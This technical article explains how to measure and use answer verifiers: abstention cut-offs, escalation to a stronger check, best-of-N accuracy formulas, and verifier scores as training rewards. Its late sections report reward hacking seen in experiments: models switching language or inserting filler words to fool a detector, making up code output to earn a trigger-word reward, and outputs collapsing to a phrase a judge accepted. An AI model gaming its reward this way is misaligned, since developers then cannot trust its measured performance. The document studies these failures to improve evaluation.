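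The right-hand side is the formula for verifier gain, with confidence in place of the verifier's score. Abstaining raises accuracy if the gap is positive, has no effect if it is zero, and lowers accuracy if it is negative. The gap was negative when Liang and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full reasoning behind Polaris-4B's AIME answers. GPT-4o accepted 69.8% of the correct answers and 72.4% of the incorrect ones, so keeping only the accepted answers would have lowered accuracy from 75.4% to about 74.7%.

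Accuracy keeps rising with the cut-off only if each increase removes a larger share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. A positive gap at every cut-off doesn't guarantee this.

Gu and colleagues set the cut-off on 200 labelled questions so that the system would answer wrongly on at most 10% of all questions. To allow for sampling error, they required slightly less than 10% on the labelled set, or at most 19 wrong answers. This guarantees the 10% limit on average, provided that new questions resemble the labelled ones. The results below use a reward model for the weights. The last column is the gap that the formula implies:

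| Questions | Generator | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy when answering | Share answered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 87.3% | 90.4% | 94% | 0.26 |
| MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.8% | 87.4% | 75% | 0.58 |
| MATH, hardest level | Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 83.7% | 55% | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 66.8% | 27% | 0.19 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 81.6% | 53% | 0.29 |
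| HotpotQA | Gemma-4-E4B | 72.8% | 83.4% | 56% | 0.30 |

HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages. Gu and colleagues describe the gains on HotpotQA as small, and the gaps are narrow, but accuracy rose by 11 to 18 points. Under the formula, a narrow gap can produce a large gain if the system answers few questions.

The 10% limit on wrong answers is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Qwen3-1.7B gave wrong answers to 9% of the HotpotQA questions, but that was a third of the questions it answered. Tightening the limit to 5% cut the share of HotpotQA questions that Qwen3-8B answered from 53% to 13%, but raised its accuracy only from 81.6% to 83.2%. So the higher cut-off removed right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

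On the MATH questions with Qwen3-1.7B, the system's abstentions partly reflected unfinished answers. The generator hit its token limit in 69% of its attempts at questions the system declined, compared with 27% of all attempts. The grading software also marked some correct answers wrong because of a leftover formatting tag. Fixing this raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.9% when the system answered every question.

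### Use two cut-offs and a stronger check

Declining to answer is wasteful if a slower but more reliable check is available, such as an expert or a long test suite. A developer can then accept answers above a high cut-off, reject those below a low one, and send the rest to the stronger check. Suppose the evaluator with 90% pairwise accuracy scores answers of which half are correct, and the stronger check is always right. Placing the cut-offs at equal distances on either side of the midpoint gives:

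| Distance from the midpoint (standard deviations) | Answers sent to the stronger check | Answers misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 8% |
| 1 | 51% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 1% |

Checking about a quarter of the answers removes more than half of the errors, because most errors are close to the midpoint.

The distance between the two cut-offs depends on the losses assigned to checking and to each kind of error. Suppose using the stronger check once has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer 10, and rejecting a right one 5. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected loss is $10(1-p)$ for accepting, $5p$ for rejecting and 1 for checking. Accepting has the lowest expected loss above 0.9, rejecting below 0.2, and checking in between. If both errors have a loss of only 2, the two cut-offs meet at 0.5 and the stronger check never lowers the expected loss. *When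 to Trust the Cheap Check* proves that a rule with two cut-offs minimizes this kind of total loss if the weaker evaluator's scores are calibrated.

Calibration doesn't ensure that the rule saves much, because a calibrated verifier can still separate answers poorly, like verifier D in the fourth section. The savings come from scores near 0 and 1, and the paper's tests on MATH show how these become rarer on harder problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions and DeepSeek-Chat scored them from 0 to 1:

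| Difficulty level | Base rate | Mean score, correct | Mean score, incorrect | Difference of means | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 82.7% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

Most of the decline comes from the correct answers. Their mean score falls by 0.26 between levels 2 and 5, while the mean score of incorrect answers falls by only 0.07. A lower cut-off that suits easy problems would therefore reject many more correct answers to hard problems.

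The paper also describes an algorithm that finds the cut-offs during use, without assuming calibration. The developer sets a limit for each error, such as accepting at most 15% of wrong answers unchecked. When the stronger check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper cut-off by 0.85 of a small step if the answer scored above it, and lowers the cut-off by 0.15 of a step if the answer scored below it. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the cut-off. The lower cut-off moves similarly in response to correct answers.

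The algorithm also sends a small random share of the answers outside the middle range to the stronger check, and gives those results extra weight to make up for how few are checked. Without these spot checks, it could accept wrong answers indefinitely without detecting them.

In the experiments, the generator tried again after each rejection until the system accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. On level 5 problems, sending every answer to the stronger check gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks per problem. Using two cut-offs gave 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, which is 29% fewer checks and a loss of 3.5 percentage points. The stronger check compared each answer with the known solution, which a human reviewer usually couldn't do.

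The savings were larger on small Sudoku puzzles, where the system judged one move at a time:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Stronger checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap evaluator only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Two cut-offs, 30% limit on each error | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Two cut-offs, 5% limit | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two cut-offs, 1% limit | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Stronger check for every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With the 5% limit, the system achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement using 39% of the checks. The remaining 2.1 points took more than three additional checks per puzzle.

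## Predict what best-of-N selection will deliver

Best-of-N sampling returns a wrong answer if all N answers are wrong, or if a wrong answer scores higher than every correct one. Raising N makes at least one correct answer more likely, but it also makes it more likely that some wrong answer gets an unusually high score. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as N grows, even if the evaluator is very good at scoring a correct answer above a wrong one when given one of each.

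### An evaluator that gets worse with more answers

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Ten percent of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones share the top score. Every other correct answer scores higher than every other wrong one. The answers then fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of all answers | Share of the group that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 6% (2% correct, 4% wrong) | 33% |
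| Other correct answers | 18% | 100% |
| Other wrong answers | 76% | 0% |

A correct answer outscores 95% of wrong answers, and ties with the top group bring the pairwise accuracy to 95.25%.

Best-of-16 picks an answer from the highest group that appears among the 16. The chance that all 16 miss the top group is 0.94¹⁶, or 37%, so the winner comes from the top group 63% of the time. A third of those winners are correct. The chance that all 16 come from the bottom group is 0.76¹⁶, or 1%. In the remaining 36% of cases, the winner comes from the middle group and is always correct. The accuracy is therefore 0.36 + 0.63/3, or 57%.

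The next table repeats the calculation for other values of N. For comparison, it includes an evaluator with the same pairwise accuracy whose scores for correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with equal spread.

| N | Chance that at least one answer is correct | Accuracy, normal scores | Accuracy, shared top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 8 | 83% | 75% | 63% |
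| 16 | 97% | 90% | 57% |
| 64 | 100% | 99% | 35% |

The two evaluators perform almost equally well at N = 4. With the shared top score, accuracy peaks at 63% at N = 9 and then falls toward 33%, the share of correct answers in the top group. The wrong answers that cause the decline make up only 4% of all answers.

Iyengar gives the general formula as part of a planning method called SPLIT. Sort the scores into bins from lowest to highest. Let $R_b$ be the share of all answers in bin $b$ or below, with $R_0 = 0$ below the lowest bin, and let $c_b$ be the share of the answers in bin $b$ that are correct. If the system breaks ties at random,

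$$\text{accuracy}_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right) c_b.$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the highest of the N scores falls in bin $b$. As N grows, this chance approaches 1 for the top bin and 0 for every other bin.

Continuous scores need no bins. If $\pi$ is the base rate, and $G_c(y)$ and $G_w(y)$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that score below $y$, then the share of all answers below $y$ is $H(y) = \pi G_c(y) + (1-\pi)G_w(y)$, and

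$$\text{accuracy}_N = N\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G_c}\!\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right].$$

A correct answer with score $Y$ is selected if the other $N-1$ answers all score lower, which has probability $H(Y)^{N-1}$. The formula averages this probability over correct answers and multiplies it by $N\pi$, the expected number of correct answers among the $N$.

Both formulas apply to a single question, so a developer with a set of questions should calculate the accuracy for each question and average the results.

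### How far up the range selection reaches

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the same accuracy in terms of ranks. Let $u$ be an answer's position among all answers to its question, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the share of answers at that position that are correct. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

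The weight $Nu^{N-1}$ shifts toward higher percentiles as N grows. Half of all winners come from above the 84th percentile at N = 4, the 96th at N = 16 and the 99th at N = 64. Pairwise accuracy doesn't give the top percentile this extra weight.

Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as N grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere in the score range, so that higher-scoring answers there are less often correct. They also prove that changing $Q$ only in the top share $\delta$ of scores changes accuracy by at most $N\delta$. A problem in the top 0.1% of scores can therefore lower accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points at N = 16, but it can affect most selections at N = 1,000.

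### The ROC curve and the limit for large N

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, prove that best-of-N accuracy on a question depends only on the base rate and the evaluator's ROC curve for that question. Their formula follows from considering a wrong answer that scores lower than a share $F$ of the other wrong answers. If $T(F)$ is the TPR at the cut-off where the FPR is $F$, a randomly drawn answer scores below this wrong answer with probability

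$$\psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi\,(1-T(F)).$$

The wrong answer wins if all $N-1$ others score below it. For wrong answers, $F$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so averaging over $F$ and counting all N answers gives

$$\text{accuracy}_N = 1 - (1-\pi)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF.$$

Tied scores require only that the points of the ROC curve be joined by straight lines.

For N = 2, the formula reduces to $\pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)A$, where $A$ is the AUC among answers to that question. The selected answer is correct if both answers are correct, or if exactly one is and the evaluator ranks it higher. Pairwise accuracy and the base rate therefore determine best-of-2 accuracy exactly. For larger N, the shape of the ROC curve also matters.

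In the limit, only the part of the curve next to the origin counts. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%. Otherwise, if the curve is smooth near the origin and has slope $T'(0)$ there,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\text{accuracy}_N = \frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + (1-\pi)}.$$

The slope is the ratio of TPR to FPR at the strictest cut-offs. In the example, a cut-off that passes only the top score has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 5%, so the slope is 2 and the limit is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. A limit of 90% at the same base rate would require a slope of 36. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the curve becomes infinitely steep at the origin, so accuracy in the middle column of the table above keeps rising toward 100%.

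Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls with N if the ROC curve is concave. The example's curve isn't concave, because it starts with a slope of 2 and rises vertically once the cut-off reaches the other correct answers.

### Results at small N do not predict results at large N

If an evaluator's accuracy tends to a limit below 100% as N grows, then for any given N there are two other evaluators with practically the same accuracy up to that N, one with accuracy that tends to 0% and one with accuracy that tends to 100%. Dorner and colleagues construct them by altering the ROC curve only where the FPR is below some tiny $\delta$. This changes the accuracy at N by at most about $2(1-\pi)N\delta$, so the difference is too small to notice until N is large.

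If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot decline, but it could still rise to 100% after seeming to level off.

The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers, on problems from GSM8K and MATH500. The verifiers reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 10, and in most tests the final score was the average of five attempts. For a few individual questions, Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers and estimated each verifier's ROC curve. The formula's predictions very closely matched the results of simulated selection. However, the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulation, so the match confirms the formula but doesn't show how well a curve estimated from a small sample would predict results on new answers.

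On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to N = 3 answers and then diverged. Results were similar on the full GSM8K test set. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small N, but a clear gap opened between them as N grew. A developer who had tested only small N might have seen no reason to prefer either.

### Accept the first good answer instead of the best one

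Rejection sampling, which stops at the first accepted answer, depends less on the highest scores than best-of-N does, because it picks top-scoring wrong answers only in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. Its accuracy is the precision at the cut-off, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the example, a cut-off just below the middle group passes 20 correct answers and 4 wrong ones out of every 100. Rejection sampling is then right 83% of the time and needs 4.2 answers on average, while best-of-N never does better than 63%.

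Raising the cut-off removes this advantage. If only the top score passes, the accuracy is 33%, the same as the limit for best-of-N. Dorner and colleagues prove that the two methods always have the same limit under the conditions above, and that when the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of answers. On both full test sets, rejection sampling did better when the number of answers was small, and best-of-N caught up as the number grew. But rejection sampling takes an unpredictable number of attempts and is harder to run in parallel.

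Limiting the number of attempts makes the amount of computation predictable. Iyengar shows that if a share $s$ of all answers passes the cut-off, the chance of submitting a correct answer within N attempts is the precision times $1-(1-s)^N$. With the example's lower cut-off and 16 attempts, this chance is 82%, compared with 57% for best-of-16.

With real evaluators, a cut-off doesn't always beat picking the highest score. On coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that submitting the patch with the highest verifier score beat the best of three fixed cut-offs by 1.8 points with one attempt and 4.4 points with 16, partly because the cut-off sometimes rejected every patch, which counted as a failure. Weaver combines many weak verifiers, and picking the answer it scored highest gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On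 GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

### How well SPLIT forecast real systems

Iyengar fitted SPLIT to a small labelled pilot and forecast the accuracy for larger N. The comparison was a power law, a smooth curve fitted to the accuracy within the pilot. The last two columns give the average error in percentage points:

| Selection rule and data | Largest N | SPLIT | Power law |
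|---|---|---|---|
| Any accepted answer, simulated verifier, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Any accepted program, public tests, CodeContests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Any accepted program, original tests, HumanEval | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Any accepted patch, verifier with a cut-off, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Highest-scoring patch, same verifier, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

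SPLIT had the smaller error wherever the system chose at random among accepted answers, though with real tests the advantage was well under a point. It had the larger error in the only real test of best-of-N forecasts, where resampling each task's six pilot attempts also did better than SPLIT, with an average error of 2.1 points.

The less accurate forecasts depended heavily on assumptions about the highest scores, and six attempts per task provide little information about the top few percent. Pooling the score distributions across tasks overestimated accuracy by 5.3 points at N = 16, and allowing for each task's offset reduced the error to 2.4 points. When Iyengar then replaced the observed upper tails with normal ones, the forecast was 7.4 points too low.

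The power law's success is also weak evidence that it would work for larger N. The prediction extended only from the pilot's six attempts to sixteen, and at N = 16 the power law's error was 2.3 points, about the same as SPLIT's. In the example above, a power law fitted to the first few values of N would predict continued growth and miss the decline.

### When wrong answers have more widely spread scores

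A shared top score is an extreme case, but a difference in spread can produce the same rise and fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normal scores, with means $m_c$ and $m_w$ and standard deviations $s_c$ and $s_w$. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the larger spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls toward zero. The two highest scores are about equal when N reaches

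$$N^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(m_c-m_w)^2}{2(s_w-s_c)^2}\right).$$

This turning point is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose the means differ by 2 and the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. Then $N^*$ is about 3,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 7 if it is 2.

The formula can also mislead if the scores aren't normally distributed. For the verifier scores in *UniScale*, where wrong answers were more widely spread, it gives a turning point of about 28, which would put the highest scores near 1.36 on a scale that stops at 1. Most correct answers score close to 1, so the share of answers scoring near 1 that are correct matters far more than the two standard deviations.

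Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher scores on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, as it did on GSM8K in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

They also propose a way to stop early without labels. After at least 32 answers, the system fits two normal curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stops if N has passed the estimated turning point. With a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, this reduced both the loss of accuracy and the number of answers generated. It would help little with the shared top score, because unlabelled scores can't show that two thirds of the answers at the top are wrong.

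### How often the decline occurs

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in accuracy in public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt were correct at least as often as its answers overall. The six exceptions were all on the coding benchmark MBPP+. One of those reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 points by N = 32. Three others were 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than picking an answer at random.

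Gui and colleagues used half of the data to detect a bad top group and set a limit on N, then tested the limit on the other half. Compared with best-of-32, the limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average in the six bad cases and by 0.85 points over all 65 combinations.

Pairwise accuracy and the share of top-scoring answers that were correct predicted about equally well where a limit would help. So in these data, the reward models that did badly at the top mostly ranked answers poorly in general, unlike the evaluator in the example. But with only 32 answers per prompt, the test couldn't reveal problems confined to the top 1% of scores.

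### Label the top few percent

Before choosing N, a developer should check what share of the highest-scoring answers to each question is wrong. Scoring usually takes less work than labelling, so it makes sense to score many answers and label only those with the highest scores.

The simplest test is to draw N answers to each of 100 questions and check only whether the evaluator's top-scoring answer to each question is correct. The share of these answers that are correct estimates best-of-N accuracy, with a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, or 5 with 400 questions. If all 100 are correct, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

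A somewhat larger test also shows whether a smaller N would do better. One could draw 64 answers to each of 100 questions, score all 6,400, and label the eight highest-scoring answers to each question, 800 in total. That is enough to find the accuracy at N = 64. It also covers most cases at N = 16, because the highest-scoring answer in a random draw of 16 from the 64 is among the labelled eight 91% of the time. If the answers ranked first or second are wrong more often than those ranked lower among the eight, a smaller N or a cut-off may work better. In the example, about two thirds of the top-ranked answers would be wrong, while almost all of those ranked eighth would be correct.

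The eight to sixteen answers per question recommended for measuring the overlap are too few to predict the results of best-of-N selection if N will be 64. Even a test with 64 answers per question can't establish what happens at larger N. A kind of wrong answer that always gets the highest score but makes up 0.1% of all answers would appear in 6% of batches of 64 and 63% of batches of 1,000.

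## Decide whether the scores can serve as a training reward

An evaluator that works well for best-of-N selection may not work well as a training reward. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, which then writes answers unlike the ones in the developer's test. Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, so a developer can measure the evaluator's errors once and expect them to stay about the same.

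### Two verifiers that select equally well but train differently

Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their verifier for coding agents, A and B. On SWE-bench Verified, picking the highest-scoring attempt at each task raised the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points with A and 4.5 with B. But when the scores were used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with A, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

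A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its expected calibration error was about a third of B's. B's scores for successful and failed attempts overlapped. On the eight tasks that Shum and colleagues plotted, a cut-off could separate most of A's scores for successful attempts from its scores for failed ones.

Overlap could harm training because, in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer's score determines how strongly training pushes the generator toward that answer. If a failed attempt outscores a successful one, training pushes the generator more strongly toward the failed attempt. Among all pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, the share in which this happens is 1 − AUC, so B misordered about 95 more of every 1,000 pairs than A did.

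The argument explains why B would train more slowly, but not why training would collapse. A pair pushes the generator the right way when the correct answer scores higher, and most pairs do this whenever the AUC is above 0.5. The size of each score gap also matters. One evaluator in the second section ranked nine of ten pairs correctly, but its one mistake was so large that incorrect answers scored higher on average.

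A calibrated verifier does not in general give the same average update as the true labels, although Shum and colleagues also argue that it does. If half of the attempts at a task succeed and a verifier scores every attempt 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but the agent learns nothing because all the scores are the same. The training algorithm in their paper also compares attempts at the same task with each other, which cancels any miscalibration that raises all the scores equally.

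The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because the two verifiers had different training data as well as different calibration:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful to failed attempts | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Attempts written by | Several models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Tasks taken from | Several datasets | One dataset |

The ratio of successful to failed attempts mainly affects calibration. In a separate comparison on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:4 raised the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.30 but lowered the AUC only from 0.755 to 0.742.

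Shum and colleagues later trained agents with four different rewards. One came from a reward model that selected attempts comparably well but had a lower AUC and poor calibration. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests plus final verifier | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
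| Final verifier only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated model did much worse everywhere, but it was trained on only 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for the final verifier. So this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap or calibration either.

The best reward in the table adds the verifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1, to 1 if the attempt passes the tests, to 0 if it fails them, and to −0.5 if the agent didn't finish. A passing attempt can therefore never earn less than a failing one, however much the verifier's scores overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with this reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% when the reward used tests alone.

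### Why overlap by itself should only slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the direction of training from Youden's J. Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability $\pi$, and an evaluator gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is then the TPR for correct answers and the FPR for incorrect ones. Group relative policy optimization subtracts the group's average from every reward, which leaves the difference between the two unchanged, and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. The result is each answer's advantage, and on average

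$$\text{advantage if correct} - \text{advantage if incorrect} = \frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

Let a single adjustable weight $z$ determine the share of correct answers, with $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The average update to $z$ is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the difference in advantage, and a small change in $z$ changes $\pi$ by $\pi(1-\pi)$ times as much. With a learning rate of $\eta$, accuracy changes at the rate

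$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2.$$

The factors other than $J$ are positive, so accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, stays the same if $J$ is zero and falls if $J$ is negative.

If the evaluator's raw score is the reward, the same steps give the same formula, with the difference between the two mean scores in place of $J$. Scores with overlapping distributions can therefore still train a generator in the right direction, as long as correct answers score higher on average. Only score differences between answers to the same question count (see the sixth section).

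The evaluator from the second section, with normal scores, a pairwise accuracy of 90% and an overlap of 36%, has a $J$ of 0.64 when the cut-off is at the midpoint. On a question that the generator gets right half of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.5 for both this evaluator and a perfect one, so the generator's accuracy rises 64% as fast as with a perfect evaluator. Using the raw scores instead of accepting or rejecting answers would raise this to 67%. On a question the generator gets right 10% of the time, accepting or rejecting gives only 44% of the perfect evaluator's speed, because false positives also raise $\sigma$ above its value for a perfect evaluator.

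Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's results as the truth and flipped them at random to produce a chosen TPR and FPR. Each result is the average of five runs. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
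| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results change direction at zero, as the formula predicts. The theory also predicts that noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones. The results don't show this, since the runs with noisy rewards were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

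The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 differ because false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to a result about late training, but that result implies the opposite, since errors should eventually disappear faster if there are no false negatives. The formula for $\sigma$ explains the difference better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The real difference was probably smaller, because Rad and colleagues used groups of eight answers. With a TPR of 30%, nearly three quarters of these groups would at first contain no accepted answer, so the generator would learn nothing from them.

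Many developers also penalize the generator for moving far from its starting point. Accuracy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and Rad and colleagues show that this point depends on $J$. With this penalty, overlap lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

Other experiments show that models differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors in training. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the average $J$ was still 0.4.

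### Tests that accept wrong programs

Real evaluators make systematic errors. If a test suite misses a bug, the same wrong program passes every time, so the error doesn't average out over training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether such errors do lasting harm, and fixed the main hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, using either the original tests (about three per task) or the extra tests in MBPP+ (about 105 per task) as the reward. After five 400-step runs with each reward, the models trained with the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more held-out tasks. Zhang had decided in advance to call the original tests harmless if the difference was clearly below 1.5 points, and the upper 95% confidence limit was 0.75. Both sets of models improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out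 MBPP tasks.

The original tests made training look more successful than it was, with an average reward 8.4 points higher than with the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 48% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as a defective extra test or a time limit.

The generator did not learn to write more of these programs. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. The share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, though for one of them a rise of four percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

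Zhang places the original tests in the region where $J$ is positive, since they still separate correct programs from wrong ones on average. When a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones over the correct ones. But it does favor wrong programs when they are the only ones that pass, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed.

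Training on the original tests may still do some harm on particular tasks. On held-out tasks where those tests were known to accept wrong programs, the Qwen models trained on them did 1.6 points worse than the others. But DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B did 1.4 points better when trained on the original tests, and Zhang had not planned this comparison. The study also covers only small models and short programs.

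### Errors that a generator can learn to trigger

Systematic errors are more dangerous when one habit triggers them on every question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with verifiers designed to make mistakes. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could check every answer.

Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true of most systematic false negatives, because the models learned to avoid them. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

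Systematic false positives were worse. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every answer earned the full reward. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

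The two words had such different effects because the model could include "Certainly" just by starting its usual reasoning with that word, but it included "python" by writing code that it couldn't run and then making up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated from the true labels. A negative value means answers with the trigger are worse than average. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear because the true part of the reward discouraged them. Triggers with a positive value could spread even if rare at first, and accuracy then levelled off too early.

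The value of $J$ before training doesn't reveal this danger. Suppose a generator answers in two styles. Its plain answers are correct half of the time, and the verifier judges them perfectly. Its answers in code are correct 10% of the time, but the verifier accepts all of them. Suppose also that the generator can easily learn to change its style but not to calculate better. Answers in code earn an average reward of 1 and plain answers 0.5, so training makes code more common:

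| Share of answers in code | Average reward | Accuracy | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53 | 48% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 30% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 10% | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy falls from 48% to 10% even though $J$ starts at 0.91 and never becomes negative. Rad and colleagues' formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, so it fails in this example, where the reward favors a style whose answers are usually wrong.

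A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers and removed half of the accepted range, so that it accepted errors in only one direction. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the one-sided range to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

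This distinction probably explains why Zhang's weak tests did so little harm. Each wrong program passed because of a gap in the tests for one task, so learning to write it wouldn't earn reward on other tasks. Even on the task with the most genuinely wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the generator had not settled on one that passed the tests.

It may also explain the collapse with Shum and colleagues' verifier B. B ranked attempts well enough to improve selection by 4.5 points, so the formula for random errors predicts slow learning, not collapse. The agent may have found a kind of failed attempt that B overrated. B may have been especially vulnerable to this because it had learned only from Claude's attempts, and the agent in training was a Qwen model. The published score distributions can't settle this because they come from a fixed set of attempts and don't show how B's scores for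 the agent's attempts changed during training.

Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses with language-model judges. In one experiment, 94% of a generator's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the generator learned to submit empty answers.

Error rates can also get worse without such an obvious trick. In a study of medical answers, a weak judge checked which criteria on a list each answer met. Early in training, the generator hadn't met 39% of the criteria for which it newly received credit, and this share later rose to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

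### Which measurements predict training results

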